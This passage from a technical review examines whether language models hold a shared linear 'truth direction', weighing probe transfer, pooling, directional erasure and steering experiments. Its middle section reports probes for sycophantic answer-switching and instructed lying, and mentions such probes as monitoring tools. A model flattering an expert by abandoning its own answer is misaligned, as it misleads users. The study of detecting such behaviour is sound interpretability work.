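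The cosines between directions from science questions, biology questions and TruthfulQA were at most 0.31, and most were below 0.17. How well a direction transferred depended on the type of task. The table shows how many percentage points the science direction gained or lost compared with choosing the option to which the model assigns the highest probability.

| Test | Qwen-2.5-1.5B | Gemma-2-2B | Llama-3.2-1B |
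|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | +20.4 | +19.7 | +5.0 |
| World history | +13.5 | +22.4 | +6.8 |
| Finishing a sentence sensibly | −11.0 | −16.7 | −26.7 |
| TruthfulQA | +4.8 | +12.9 | +8.6 |
| TruthfulQA, with its own direction | +41.5 | +38.1 | +44.9 |

Armstrong and colleagues conclude that models keep independent subspaces for different notions of a correct answer. The low cosines between tasks support this less well than the transfer results do, because sampling noise also lowers cosines. The paper's signal-to-noise ratios imply that two directions for the same science task, each estimated from a different set of fifty questions, would have a cosine of only about 0.35 in Llama-3.1-8B and 0.7 in Qwen-2.5-7B. Those values, rather than 1, are the right baseline for the cosines between tasks.

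The tasks also differ in their false examples. The wrong science options are ordinary errors, while the wrong TruthfulQA options are popular misconceptions. The right TruthfulQA options also often contain "no" or "not", and a direction fitted to that dataset can use both patterns to separate right from wrong options. Choosing a sensible ending for a sentence isn't a matter of truth, so we learn little about a truth direction when it fails on that task.

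### What transfer and pooling can show

A small calculation shows how far these two kinds of test can settle the question. Suppose that in every dataset, activations average −1 for false statements and 1 for true ones along a shared axis, and −3 and 3 along an axis specific to that dataset. The variance among true statements and among false statements is 1 on every axis. Suppose a second model has only the dataset-specific axes. The AUROCs for difference-of-means probes are as follows.

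| Training data | Test data | With a shared axis | Without one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dataset A | Dataset A | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Dataset A | Dataset B | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| Seven datasets | One of the seven | 0.98 | 0.95 |
| Seven datasets | A new dataset | 0.83 | 0.50 |
| 41 datasets | A new dataset | 0.90 | 0.50 |

Transfer from A to B is poor even when a shared axis exists, because the probe gives three times as much weight to a feature that is only noise in B as it gives to the shared axis. The shared axis alone would score 0.92 on both datasets. If the extra feature had the opposite relation to truth in B, as association does in negated statements, the score could fall to 0. Failed transfer therefore shows that the training data did not isolate a shared direction, but one may still exist.

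Conversely, a probe trained on seven pooled datasets still scores 0.95 on each even when they share no axis, because its direction is the sum of seven separate ones and the six irrelevant parts add only a little noise. Azizian and colleagues found this pattern, which would look much the same in either model.

Only datasets left out of the training tell the two models apart. With *n* training datasets and a shared axis, the AUROC on a new one is

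$$\Phi\!\left(\sqrt{\frac{2n}{n+9}}\right)$$

which rises with *n*, because the separate features average out while the shared one does not. More examples of the same datasets would not help, since they reduce only sampling noise. Liu and colleagues' probe behaved in just this way, which makes their result better evidence for a shared direction than a pooled probe's success on its own training tasks. The shared feature could still be something other than truth, such as who wrote the false answers.

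These scores don't measure what the model does with the direction. Later layers might use the shared axis, only the separate ones, or neither, and the activations at the probed layer would be the same in each case. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) found in three models that the direction that best classified a concept was not the one that best changed the output. A pooled probe that works on every dataset can be useful for monitoring a model even if it doesn't correspond to anything the model uses.

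### Five kinds of truth and two kinds of lie

*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* argues that both sides are partly right, because models have some directions that work for all kinds of truth, some that work for only one, and many in between. The team tested this mainly on Llama 3.3 70B, using data that differ in what "true" means as well as in topic.

| Dataset | Example | What counts as false or as a lie |
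|---|---|---|
| Definitional | "A triangle has three sides" | An altered statement |
| Empirical | "Water boils at 100°C at sea level" | An altered statement |
| Logical | "If A implies B and B implies C, then A implies C" | An altered statement |
| Fictional | "Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor" | An altered statement |
| Ethical | A description of an action, then "This is wrong" or "This is not wrong" | The wrong verdict |
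| Flattering | An answer to a science question after a supposed expert has named one | The model drops its earlier answer for the expert's |
| Pretended dishonesty | A statement after an instruction to pretend to be a dishonest person | The statement is true, so it breaks the instruction |

Gemini 3 Pro wrote the first four sets, altering some statements by adding "not" and others by changing a number or a name. For example, one false fictional statement gives Captain America's real name as Tony Stark. The flattering set controls for agreement with the expert. The model agrees in both the honest and the dishonest examples, which differ in whether the expert's choice matches the answer the model gave when asked alone.

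Probes trained on any one of the first five kinds worked well on the other four. Some researchers label correct statements about stories as neither true nor false. But a direction that separates right from wrong claims about Frodo also separates right from wrong claims about boiling water. The direction may therefore track agreement with whatever source settles the matter, rather than with the real world.

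The same probes failed almost completely on the last two sets, with AUROCs of about 0.55. When the training and test sets were swapped, the probe trained on flattering answers scored 0.60 on definitions, and the probe trained on pretended dishonesty scored about 0.28 on the five kinds of truth.

The way the labels combine truth with obedience partly explains the AUROC of 0.28. Suppose again that truth and obedience add separate, perpendicular vectors, *t* and *o*. In the ordinary sets, the user asks for a fact, so true minus false is 2(*t* + *o*). In the pretended-dishonesty set, the honest examples are false statements that obey the instruction, and the lies are true statements that break it, so honest minus dishonest is 2(*o* − *t*). As with requests for incorrect answers, the ranking depends on which vector is longer, and an AUROC below 0.5 means that *t* was longer than *o* at the layer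 tested. But this account is symmetrical, so it also predicts a score below 0.5 for ordinary probes on the pretended-dishonesty set, where they were near chance. The probes used logistic regression, which need not be symmetrical.

The failure on flattering answers has several possible causes. The 70-billion-parameter model switched to the expert's answer in only 8.5% of cases, mostly when it had been less confident. Some of those switches may be changes of mind rather than lies, although the results stayed the same when the team kept only questions the model had first answered correctly. Format is another possible cause, because the flattering answers follow a biography and a multiple-choice question, while most of the other statements follow "Please tell me a fact." When *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (2026) used identical templates for flattery and lying, the two directions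 were related but not the same, with cosines of 0.43 to 0.81 in the attention heads that mattered most for both.

Training a model to be an assistant seems to make its truth direction for flattery differ more from those for other kinds of truth. Probes trained on four of the other kinds, excluding ethics, scored 0.74 on flattering answers in the base versions of the 70-billion and 8-billion-parameter Llama models, but 0.62 and 0.59 in the assistant versions. Two Qwen models showed the same change only when the probes were trained with a heavier penalty on large weights.

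A probe trained on all the datasets together did about as well on each as the best individual probe. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* takes this as proof that directions for truth in general exist, which is right if such a direction is one that classifies every dataset correctly. But the test examples came from the same datasets as the training examples, so the joint direction could be a sum of one direction for statements and an unrelated one for flattery, a possibility the paper raises in its discussion. The evidence for a shared feature is much stronger among the five kinds of truth, because probes transferred between them without training on pooled datasets. This evidence is slightly weaker than it appears, since the team picked the layer and type of probe that transferred best among those five kinds.

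### Predicting transfer from geometry

Plain cosine similarity between two probes explained 56% of the variation in how well probes transferred between these datasets (R² = 0.56). Mahalanobis cosine similarity, which gives more weight to the dimensions where the data vary, explained 98%. In simulations with five kinds of data, the weighted version explained at least 95% each time, while the plain version explained between 1% and 55%.

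This weakens any argument that low cosines show separate truth directions. Azizian and colleagues' plain cosines had a correlation of 0.59 with transfer, or an R² of 0.35, so they left most of the variation in transfer unexplained. However, the 98% is less surprising than it seems, because the weighted measure is a correlation between two probes' scores, and here one of the probes was trained on the test dataset itself. That probe is nearly always right, so agreeing with it is almost the same as agreeing with the labels.

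### Removing directions in turn

If several truth directions coexist, removing one should leave the others working. The team trained a probe on all the datasets, took its direction *v* at length 1, and subtracted that component from every activation:

$$x' = x - (v\cdot x)\,v$$

They then trained a new probe on what remained and repeated the process. The first direction classified 85% to 100% of the examples correctly, depending on the dataset. The next four, each perpendicular to the others, also worked on every dataset. After removing these and further directions shared by smaller groups of datasets, they trained probes on single datasets. Those probes still did well on their own data but were close to chance on most other datasets.

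The second stage is good evidence that some information about truth is specific to one dataset. The first stage doesn't show that there are five general truth features, because one feature can produce several such directions. Suppose that true and false statements differ on average by (2, 0), but noise in the data tilts the probe's direction to (1, 1)/√2. Removing that direction leaves a difference of (1, −1), which the next probe can find. Marks and Tegmark explain in an appendix that removing the difference-of-means direction instead would make the averages of the true and false statements equal, so no linear probe on that data could then do better than a constant guess. The number of directions found therefore depends partly on how each one is removed.

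A second experiment used LEACE, a method that removes everything a linear probe could use to predict a chosen label. The team erased truth information for one kind of statement at a time and retrained all the probes. Probes for the erased kind fell to chance accuracy, while the others still classified their own data perfectly. If all truth information lay along one direction, erasing it for definitions would have erased it for empirical facts too. The retrained probes still transferred to some kinds of statement but failed completely on others, which suggests that some kinds share directions that others do not.

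### How a shared direction could form

A language model learns to predict text, so there must be some reason a shared truth direction would help with prediction. In *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) propose that it helps because true statements tend to appear near other true statements, and false statements near other false ones. A text that calls the Moon landing a hoax is more likely than most to go on to call the Earth flat. A model that represents the first claim as false can then adjust its predictions for the next one.

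They looked for this pattern in 2,913 news articles with labelled events. About 2.1% of the events were labelled as certainly false, and two events in the same article were both labelled false about twice as often as chance would predict. This shows that denied events cluster, but not that false claims do, because labels of this type record whether a text presents an event as having happened. For example, a correct report that a company did not sell a factory contains a "false" event.

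The rest of the argument uses an artificial language. Each text names a subject and its attribute, then another subject and its attribute, like "France, Paris, Churchill, British". With probability ρ both attributes are correct, and otherwise both are random. If there are many possible attributes, a model that works out from the first pair which kind of text it is reading can reduce its average error on the last word by

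$$H(\rho) = -\rho\log_2\rho-(1-\rho)\log_2(1-\rho)$$

This is 1 bit when half the texts are true and about 0.08 bits when 99% are.

A one-layer model learned to represent the difference between true and false texts even when 99% of its training texts were true. It memorised the correct attributes within about 1,000 batches, but a linear probe could not separate true from false texts until about 7,500. The model retrieves the attribute it has memorised for the subject and, in effect, subtracts the attribute in the text. When the two match, they largely cancel and leave a shorter vector. The next step rescales all vectors to a standard length, which turns the difference in length into a difference along a direction and makes the model more confident after a true statement.

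Small models trained on English sentences in the same arrangement went through the same two stages. Llama 3 8B, a full-sized model, was also sensitive to earlier falsehoods. It assigned the correct next answer about 4.6 times less probability after two false sentences than after true ones.

The theory explains why a model might track truth across topics, but Ravfogel and colleagues trained on one relation at a time, such as where people work, and left generalisation between relations to later research. A model could learn the same comparison separately for each relation and represent the results along different directions. The theory also treats whatever attribute usually accompanies a subject in training as the true one, so a falsehood that most texts repeat would count as true.

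### Facts that the model doesn't know

Vicidomini suggests that how well one direction works depends on what the model knows. He compared a logistic regression probe with the single axis along which pairs of true and false sentences differ most, using the same Qwen2.5-1.5B activations for both.

| Statements | Single axis | Logistic regression | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45 pairs of well-known facts | 0.938 | 0.989 | 0.051 |
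| 250 pairs of often obscure facts | 0.792 | 0.854 | 0.062 |
| 250 pairs mixing those with TruthfulQA | 0.638 | 0.841 | 0.203 |

The model could complete only 32% of the obscure facts correctly, and both methods scored lower on them. A low score on a difficult dataset may therefore have more to do with the model not knowing the facts than with it lacking a truth direction. Liu and colleagues acknowledge the same limit for their own data. The gap between the methods hardly changed with how much the model knew, but it grew much more when the data mixed two kinds of material.

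Vicidomini also claims that the gap shrinks within each family of models as their knowledge increases, but his figures for 14 models don't consistently show this.

| Models compared | Facts completed correctly | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2, 1B and 3B | 36% and 42% | 0.141 and 0.118 |
| Qwen2.5, 0.5B, 1.5B and 3B | 28%, 32% and 38% | 0.057, 0.062 and 0.051 |
| Granite, 1B and 3B | 26% and 34% | 0.144 and 0.150 |
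| Gemma-2-2B, assistant and base | 34% and 36% | 0.007 and 0.098 |

Only the Llama pair clearly fits. In Gemma, the version that completed slightly fewer facts had by far the smaller gap.

He attributes the large gap on mixed data to using one direction for many kinds of fact. The axes for different categories of fact do differ, and the pattern of differences is similar in all 14 models, so it isn't just noise. But logistic regression also produces a single direction, because the sum of several directions is itself a direction. So a single direction did reach 0.841 on the mixed data, but it was not the axis along which the pairs differed most.

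## Whether directions from different contrasts steer a model alike

A probe can find a direction that the model's later layers never use. To test whether they use it, researchers steer the model by adding the direction to its activations and see whether its output changes.

### Measuring a steering effect

Marks and Tegmark gave LLaMA-2 models two Spanish translations with verdicts, then a new translation followed by "This statement is:". They added each direction to the activations at the end of the new statement, and recorded the probability of TRUE minus the probability of FALSE. Let *D*_T and *D*_F be the averages of this difference for true and false statements without steering, and *D*\* the average for false statements with it. The normalised indirect effect is

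$$\text{NIE} = \frac{D^{*} - D_F}{D_T - D_F}$$

Suppose true statements average 0.8 and false ones −0.6, and steering raises the false ones to 0.45. The effect is then 1.05 / 1.4 = 0.75. An effect of 0 means nothing changed, and 1 means the model labels false statements TRUE as confidently as it labels true ones. Marks and Tegmark also ran the reverse test, subtracting the direction from true statements.

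The effect of steering depends on the length of the added vector as well as its direction. Marks and Tegmark scaled each direction so that adding it to the average activation for false training statements gives the same probe score as the average for true ones. For the difference of means, the scaled vector is μ_T − μ_F. A logistic regression direction at 60 degrees to that vector is scaled to be half as long, and adding it moves the activation only a quarter of the way along the line from the false average to the true one.

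### Which training statements gave effective directions

The table gives the effects on Spanish translations, which were not used to find any of the directions. In each cell, the first number is for steering the model to treat false statements as true, and the second is for the reverse.

| Training statements | Difference of means, 13B | Logistic regression, 13B | Difference of means, 70B | Logistic regression, 70B |
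|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | 0.77, 0.90 | 0.13, 0.19 | 0.58, 0.89 | 0.55, 0.99 |
| Cities and negated cities | 0.85, 0.97 | 0.33, 0.52 | 0.81, 0.95 | 0.61, 1.00 |
| "Larger than" | 0.71, 0.79 | 0.28, 0.27 | 0.67, 1.01 | 0.61, 0.96 |
| "Larger than" and "smaller than" | 0.26, 0.53 | 0.07, 0.13 | 0.66, 1.03 | 0.54, 1.02 |
| Likely and unlikely text | 0.70, 0.54 | 0.05, 0.08 | 0.68, 0.27 | 0.18, 0.46 |

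In the 13-billion-parameter model, adding negated statements about cities to the training data raised the effect of the difference-of-means direction from 0.77 to 0.85, but adding "smaller than" statements to "larger than" statements lowered it from 0.71 to 0.26. Marks and Tegmark found the second result surprising, because the probe trained on both kinds of number statements classified statements about translations more accurately than the one trained on "larger than" alone.

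Averaging may partly explain this result. Pooling two equally large, balanced datasets averages their differences of means. If steering effects also average, the "smaller than" direction alone must have had an effect of about −0.19, since 0.71 and −0.19 average to 0.26. The same calculation for turning true statements false gives 0.27, so the direction would hardly have steered the model consistently either way. For negated cities, the calculation gives 0.93 and 1.04, so their direction would have steered slightly better than the original one.

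This fits the opposite directions along which the two number sets separate in the 13-billion-parameter model, since averaging them cancels much of the vector. In the 70-billion-parameter model, where the directions agree, adding "smaller than" made almost no difference to the effect. The part that cancels is a nuisance for a classifier, so removing it can improve accuracy. But it evidently contributed to steering, and nobody has explained why a feature that reverses between two kinds of number comparison should affect verdicts on Spanish words. (Effects on probabilities don't add up exactly, so these figures are only rough.)

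### Steering with likely text

The last row of the table weakens the case that these directions work by changing whether the model treats a statement as true. The passages of likely and unlikely text do not contrast true statements with false ones, yet their difference of means had an effect of 0.70 in the smaller model, almost the same as that of the "larger than" direction.

The choice of test statements may explain this. Truth and the probability of the text have a correlation of 0.95 across the translations, so a model could judge most of them correctly from how likely the English word is. Steering it towards "likely" would then make it answer TRUE. The city direction also contains likelihood, so its effect of 0.77 could come from its truth component, its likelihood component or both.

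Two details favour truth over likelihood as the explanation for the steering effect. Negated statements about cities have the opposite relation between truth and likelihood, so adding them should remove much of the likelihood from the direction, yet the effect increased. The likely-text direction was also much worse at making the 70-billion-parameter model treat true statements as false, with an effect of 0.27 compared with 0.89 for the cities direction.

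A better test would steer verdicts on negated translations, where likelihood and truth usually conflict. If added likelihood makes later layers represent the two words as matching, it should push a sentence containing "not" towards FALSE, whereas a truth direction should push it towards TRUE.

### Why a better classifier can steer worse

Adjusting a direction to cancel noise helps a probe classify statements but doesn't help steer the model. Suppose true and false statements differ by 2 on one axis, and the same random noise affects this axis and a second one. Subtracting the second number from the first removes the noise, so the best probe is (1, −1). The difference of means is (2, 0), which leaves the noise in and classifies less well. But steering along the probe's direction wastes part of the push on the second axis, where true and false statements have the same average, and may move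 the activation to a point that no real text produces.

*Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* tests this explanation with a series of directions between the two extremes:

$$\theta_\lambda \propto (\Sigma_{\text{within}} + \lambda I)^{-1}(\mu_T - \mu_F)$$

When λ is small, the formula corrects strongly for noise. As λ grows, the direction approaches the plain difference of means. Every direction in the series comes from the same true and false answers in TruthfulQA. To account for unequal pushes, the experimenters measured how much each direction disturbed the model's predictions on unrelated sentences and compared directions at the same level of disturbance.

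In three recent models with 8 to 12 billion parameters, the best probes for truthfulness and for sentiment had AUROCs of 0.96 to 0.98, while the difference of means scored 0.60 to 0.89. But when used to steer truthfulness, the best probe changed the margin between the true answer and the strongest false one only 21% to 64% as much as the difference of means did. Unequal pushes therefore can't be the whole reason logistic regression steered Marks and Tegmark's smaller model so poorly.

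For sentiment, the best probe steered about as well as the difference of means, and some directions between the two had effects 27% to 56% larger. That advantage shrank or disappeared when the texts used for steering resembled those used to find the direction. The size of the gap between reading and steering therefore depends on the concept and the test, but a gap appeared in 59 of 60 combinations of model, layer and concept.

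The effect on the model varied several-fold in this experiment even though the false answers stayed the same. Comparing the steering effects of two foils therefore requires finding both directions with the same method, since otherwise any difference may come from the method.

### Correct words compared with random words

Steering can also raise a correct answer's probability by making many words more likely at once. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* controls for this by stopping each statement before its final word or phrase. After "The city of Riga is in", for example, the researchers add the direction or subtract it, and record the change in log probability for the correct ending and for a random ending of the same length. If *c* is the correct ending and *r* the random one, the effect specific to the correct ending is

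$$\beta = (\Delta_c^{+} - \Delta_c^{-}) - (\Delta_r^{+} - \Delta_r^{-})$$

If switching from subtraction to addition raises the correct ending by 1.0 and the random one by 0.6, then β is 0.4, and the 0.6 that both endings share is a general shift. The researchers divide β by the variation that their statistical model leaves unexplained, take the absolute value, and pool the results across 16 models and three datasets.

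| Direction | Weaker push | Stronger push | 95% interval, stronger push | Significant cases, stronger push |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference of means | 0.068 | 0.155 | 0.116 to 0.193 | 24 of 48 |
| Bürger and colleagues' truth-and-polarity method | 0.329 | 0.411 | 0.332 to 0.491 | 40 of 48 |
| "Is true" classifier on the last token | 0.253 | 0.334 | 0.267 to 0.402 | 34 of 48 |
| "Is true" classifier on all tokens | 0.350 | 0.439 | 0.357 to 0.520 | 41 of 48 |

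This measure is called the "normalized interaction effect" and has the same abbreviation, NIE, as Marks and Tegmark's measure, but the two measures' values aren't comparable. Marks and Tegmark's 0.77 is a share of the distance between the model's verdicts on false and true statements, so a value of 1 would be the full distance. The 0.155 here is in units of unexplained variation and has no natural maximum.

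The difference of means mostly came out ahead in the earlier experiments but comes last here. These rankings seem to conflict, but the experiments compared it with different methods and intervened at different points. Marks and Tegmark steered at the end of a complete statement, which is also where they found their directions. Here the researchers steered before the ending, when the sentence wasn't yet true or false. The difference of means comes from completed statements, so it may contain features that mean little at that earlier point. The researchers also set the steering strength for each direction by the spread of that probe's scores, so the four directions may not disturb the model equally.

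The two highest results, 0.411 and 0.439, have widely overlapping intervals. The "is true" classifiers contrasted true statements with both false statements and statements about invented things, while the truth-and-polarity method used only false ones. Directions from either contrast can evidently affect the output, but the training methods also differ, so the comparison doesn't show how much the invented statements changed the effect. Ignoring the sign also weakens the comparison, because a direction that made correct endings less likely would count as much as one that made them more likely.

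A method can also steer a model well despite being worse at reading truth from it. The truth-and-polarity method steered almost as well as the best classifier, although it was much worse at recognising statements without a truth value and transferred less well to new topics.

### General and specific directions

*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* compares a direction trained on many kinds of truth and lying with 14 directions, each specific to one dataset. The researchers steered Llama-3.1-8B on 1,024 factual questions. For each question, they paired the correct answer with a wrong one of the same type, such as another person's name, and measured how much steering changed the gap between the two answers' log probabilities.

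| Questions | Specific directions, average | General direction |
|---|---|---|
| All | +0.05 | −0.07 |
| The tenth on which the model already favoured the correct answer most | About +0.10 | About −0.11 |

These effects are small. A change of 0.05 multiplies the odds of the correct answer over the wrong one by about 1.05, and a change of −0.07 by about 0.93. Steering had almost no effect on questions where the model initially gave the wrong answer a higher probability, so it mostly changed the model's confidence in answers that were already more probable.

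An effect this small is hard to interpret without knowing what steering in a random direction would do. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* reports this comparison for quiz questions that the models had got wrong but sometimes answered correctly. Steering towards "unknown" corrected 11%, 3% and 3% of these errors in the three models, while steering in a random direction corrected 6%, 6% and 9%.

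The specific directions that helped did so mostly by making the wrong answer less likely, without changing the probability of the correct one. The general direction made both answers more likely, especially the wrong one. The team proposes that only the specific directions affect the output, and that the general one may be a sum of them. The test also favoured the specific directions, since many of them came from factual statements, while the general direction had to cover flattery as well. The direction for flattery alone did even more harm than the general one.

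A plain sum of the 14 specific directions doesn't quite account for the numbers. Their average of +0.05 includes the flattery direction, so an even mixture of them should also have helped slightly. The general direction either gives extra weight to the harmful ones or contains something that none of the 14 do. The model was not ignoring the general direction, because its output changed, though in the wrong way.

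### Many directions can flip the same answer

Yu, Bulusu and colleagues (2025), in *From Directions to Cones*, found several perpendicular directions that each steer a model's answers about truth, which would not be expected if steering identified a single truth direction. They asked models to answer "Yes" or "No" to simple statements about cities, chemical elements and animals. They then searched for vectors that made a model answer "Yes" to false statements when added and "No" to true ones when removed, while leaving its answers to unrelated requests almost unchanged.

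In Qwen2.5-7B, random positive mixtures of five mutually perpendicular vectors flipped 100% of the answers. The rate was similar in Gemma-2-9B, at 97.3%, but in Gemma-2-2B it fell from 100% with two vectors to 27.1% with five. Only the first vector in each set had any noticeable cosine similarity with the difference of means, at most 0.23 in Gemma-2-9B.

These vectors may not represent truth, because the search optimized them to produce particular answers. A vector that represents agreement would pass the same test. When Yu and colleagues allowed any word as an answer, the models sometimes responded with "Sí" or "Nein", so the vectors probably encode more than one English word, but a general tendency to agree would also produce such answers. Marks and Tegmark's test has a similar weakness, since the correct answer for a true statement was always TRUE. Asking whether a statement is false would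 help distinguish truth from agreement, because a truth direction should then produce "No".

Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Confidence Manifold*, try to put an upper bound on the number of directions involved. They swapped part of the activation between correct and incorrect answers, and found that at most five dimensions were needed to flip the predicted correctness. Steering along a learned direction also changed Qwen2-7B's hallucination rate by 9.1 percentage points. They argue that the dimensions are necessary as well, because a probe's accuracy falls to chance once they are erased. This shows that the probe depends on them, but to show that the model does too, they would have to erase the dimensions and find that the model's answers get worse.

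### Steering as a test of a new foil

Replacing one set of false statements with another changes a difference-of-means direction only by adding the gap between the two sets' averages, μ_F − μ_G. If the effects of small pushes add up, the new direction's steering effect is the old one plus the effect of steering with that gap alone. Researchers could therefore test whether the replacement changes the steering effect by adding only the gap between, say, ordinary false statements and invented ones. If the model's verdicts stayed the same, the two directions would steer alike, even with a large angle between them. A change in the verdicts would mean that the directions steer differently, even if they rank every statement in the same order.

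None of these experiments changes only the false statements. Marks and Tegmark come closest, but their training sets also differ in their true statements. A controlled comparison would keep the model, the true statements, the method and the amount that steering disturbs unrelated text fixed, and would include random directions. Even then, steering could fail at one layer because the model uses the direction elsewhere, and a success would show that the vector affects the answer, but not that the part of it representing truth is responsible.
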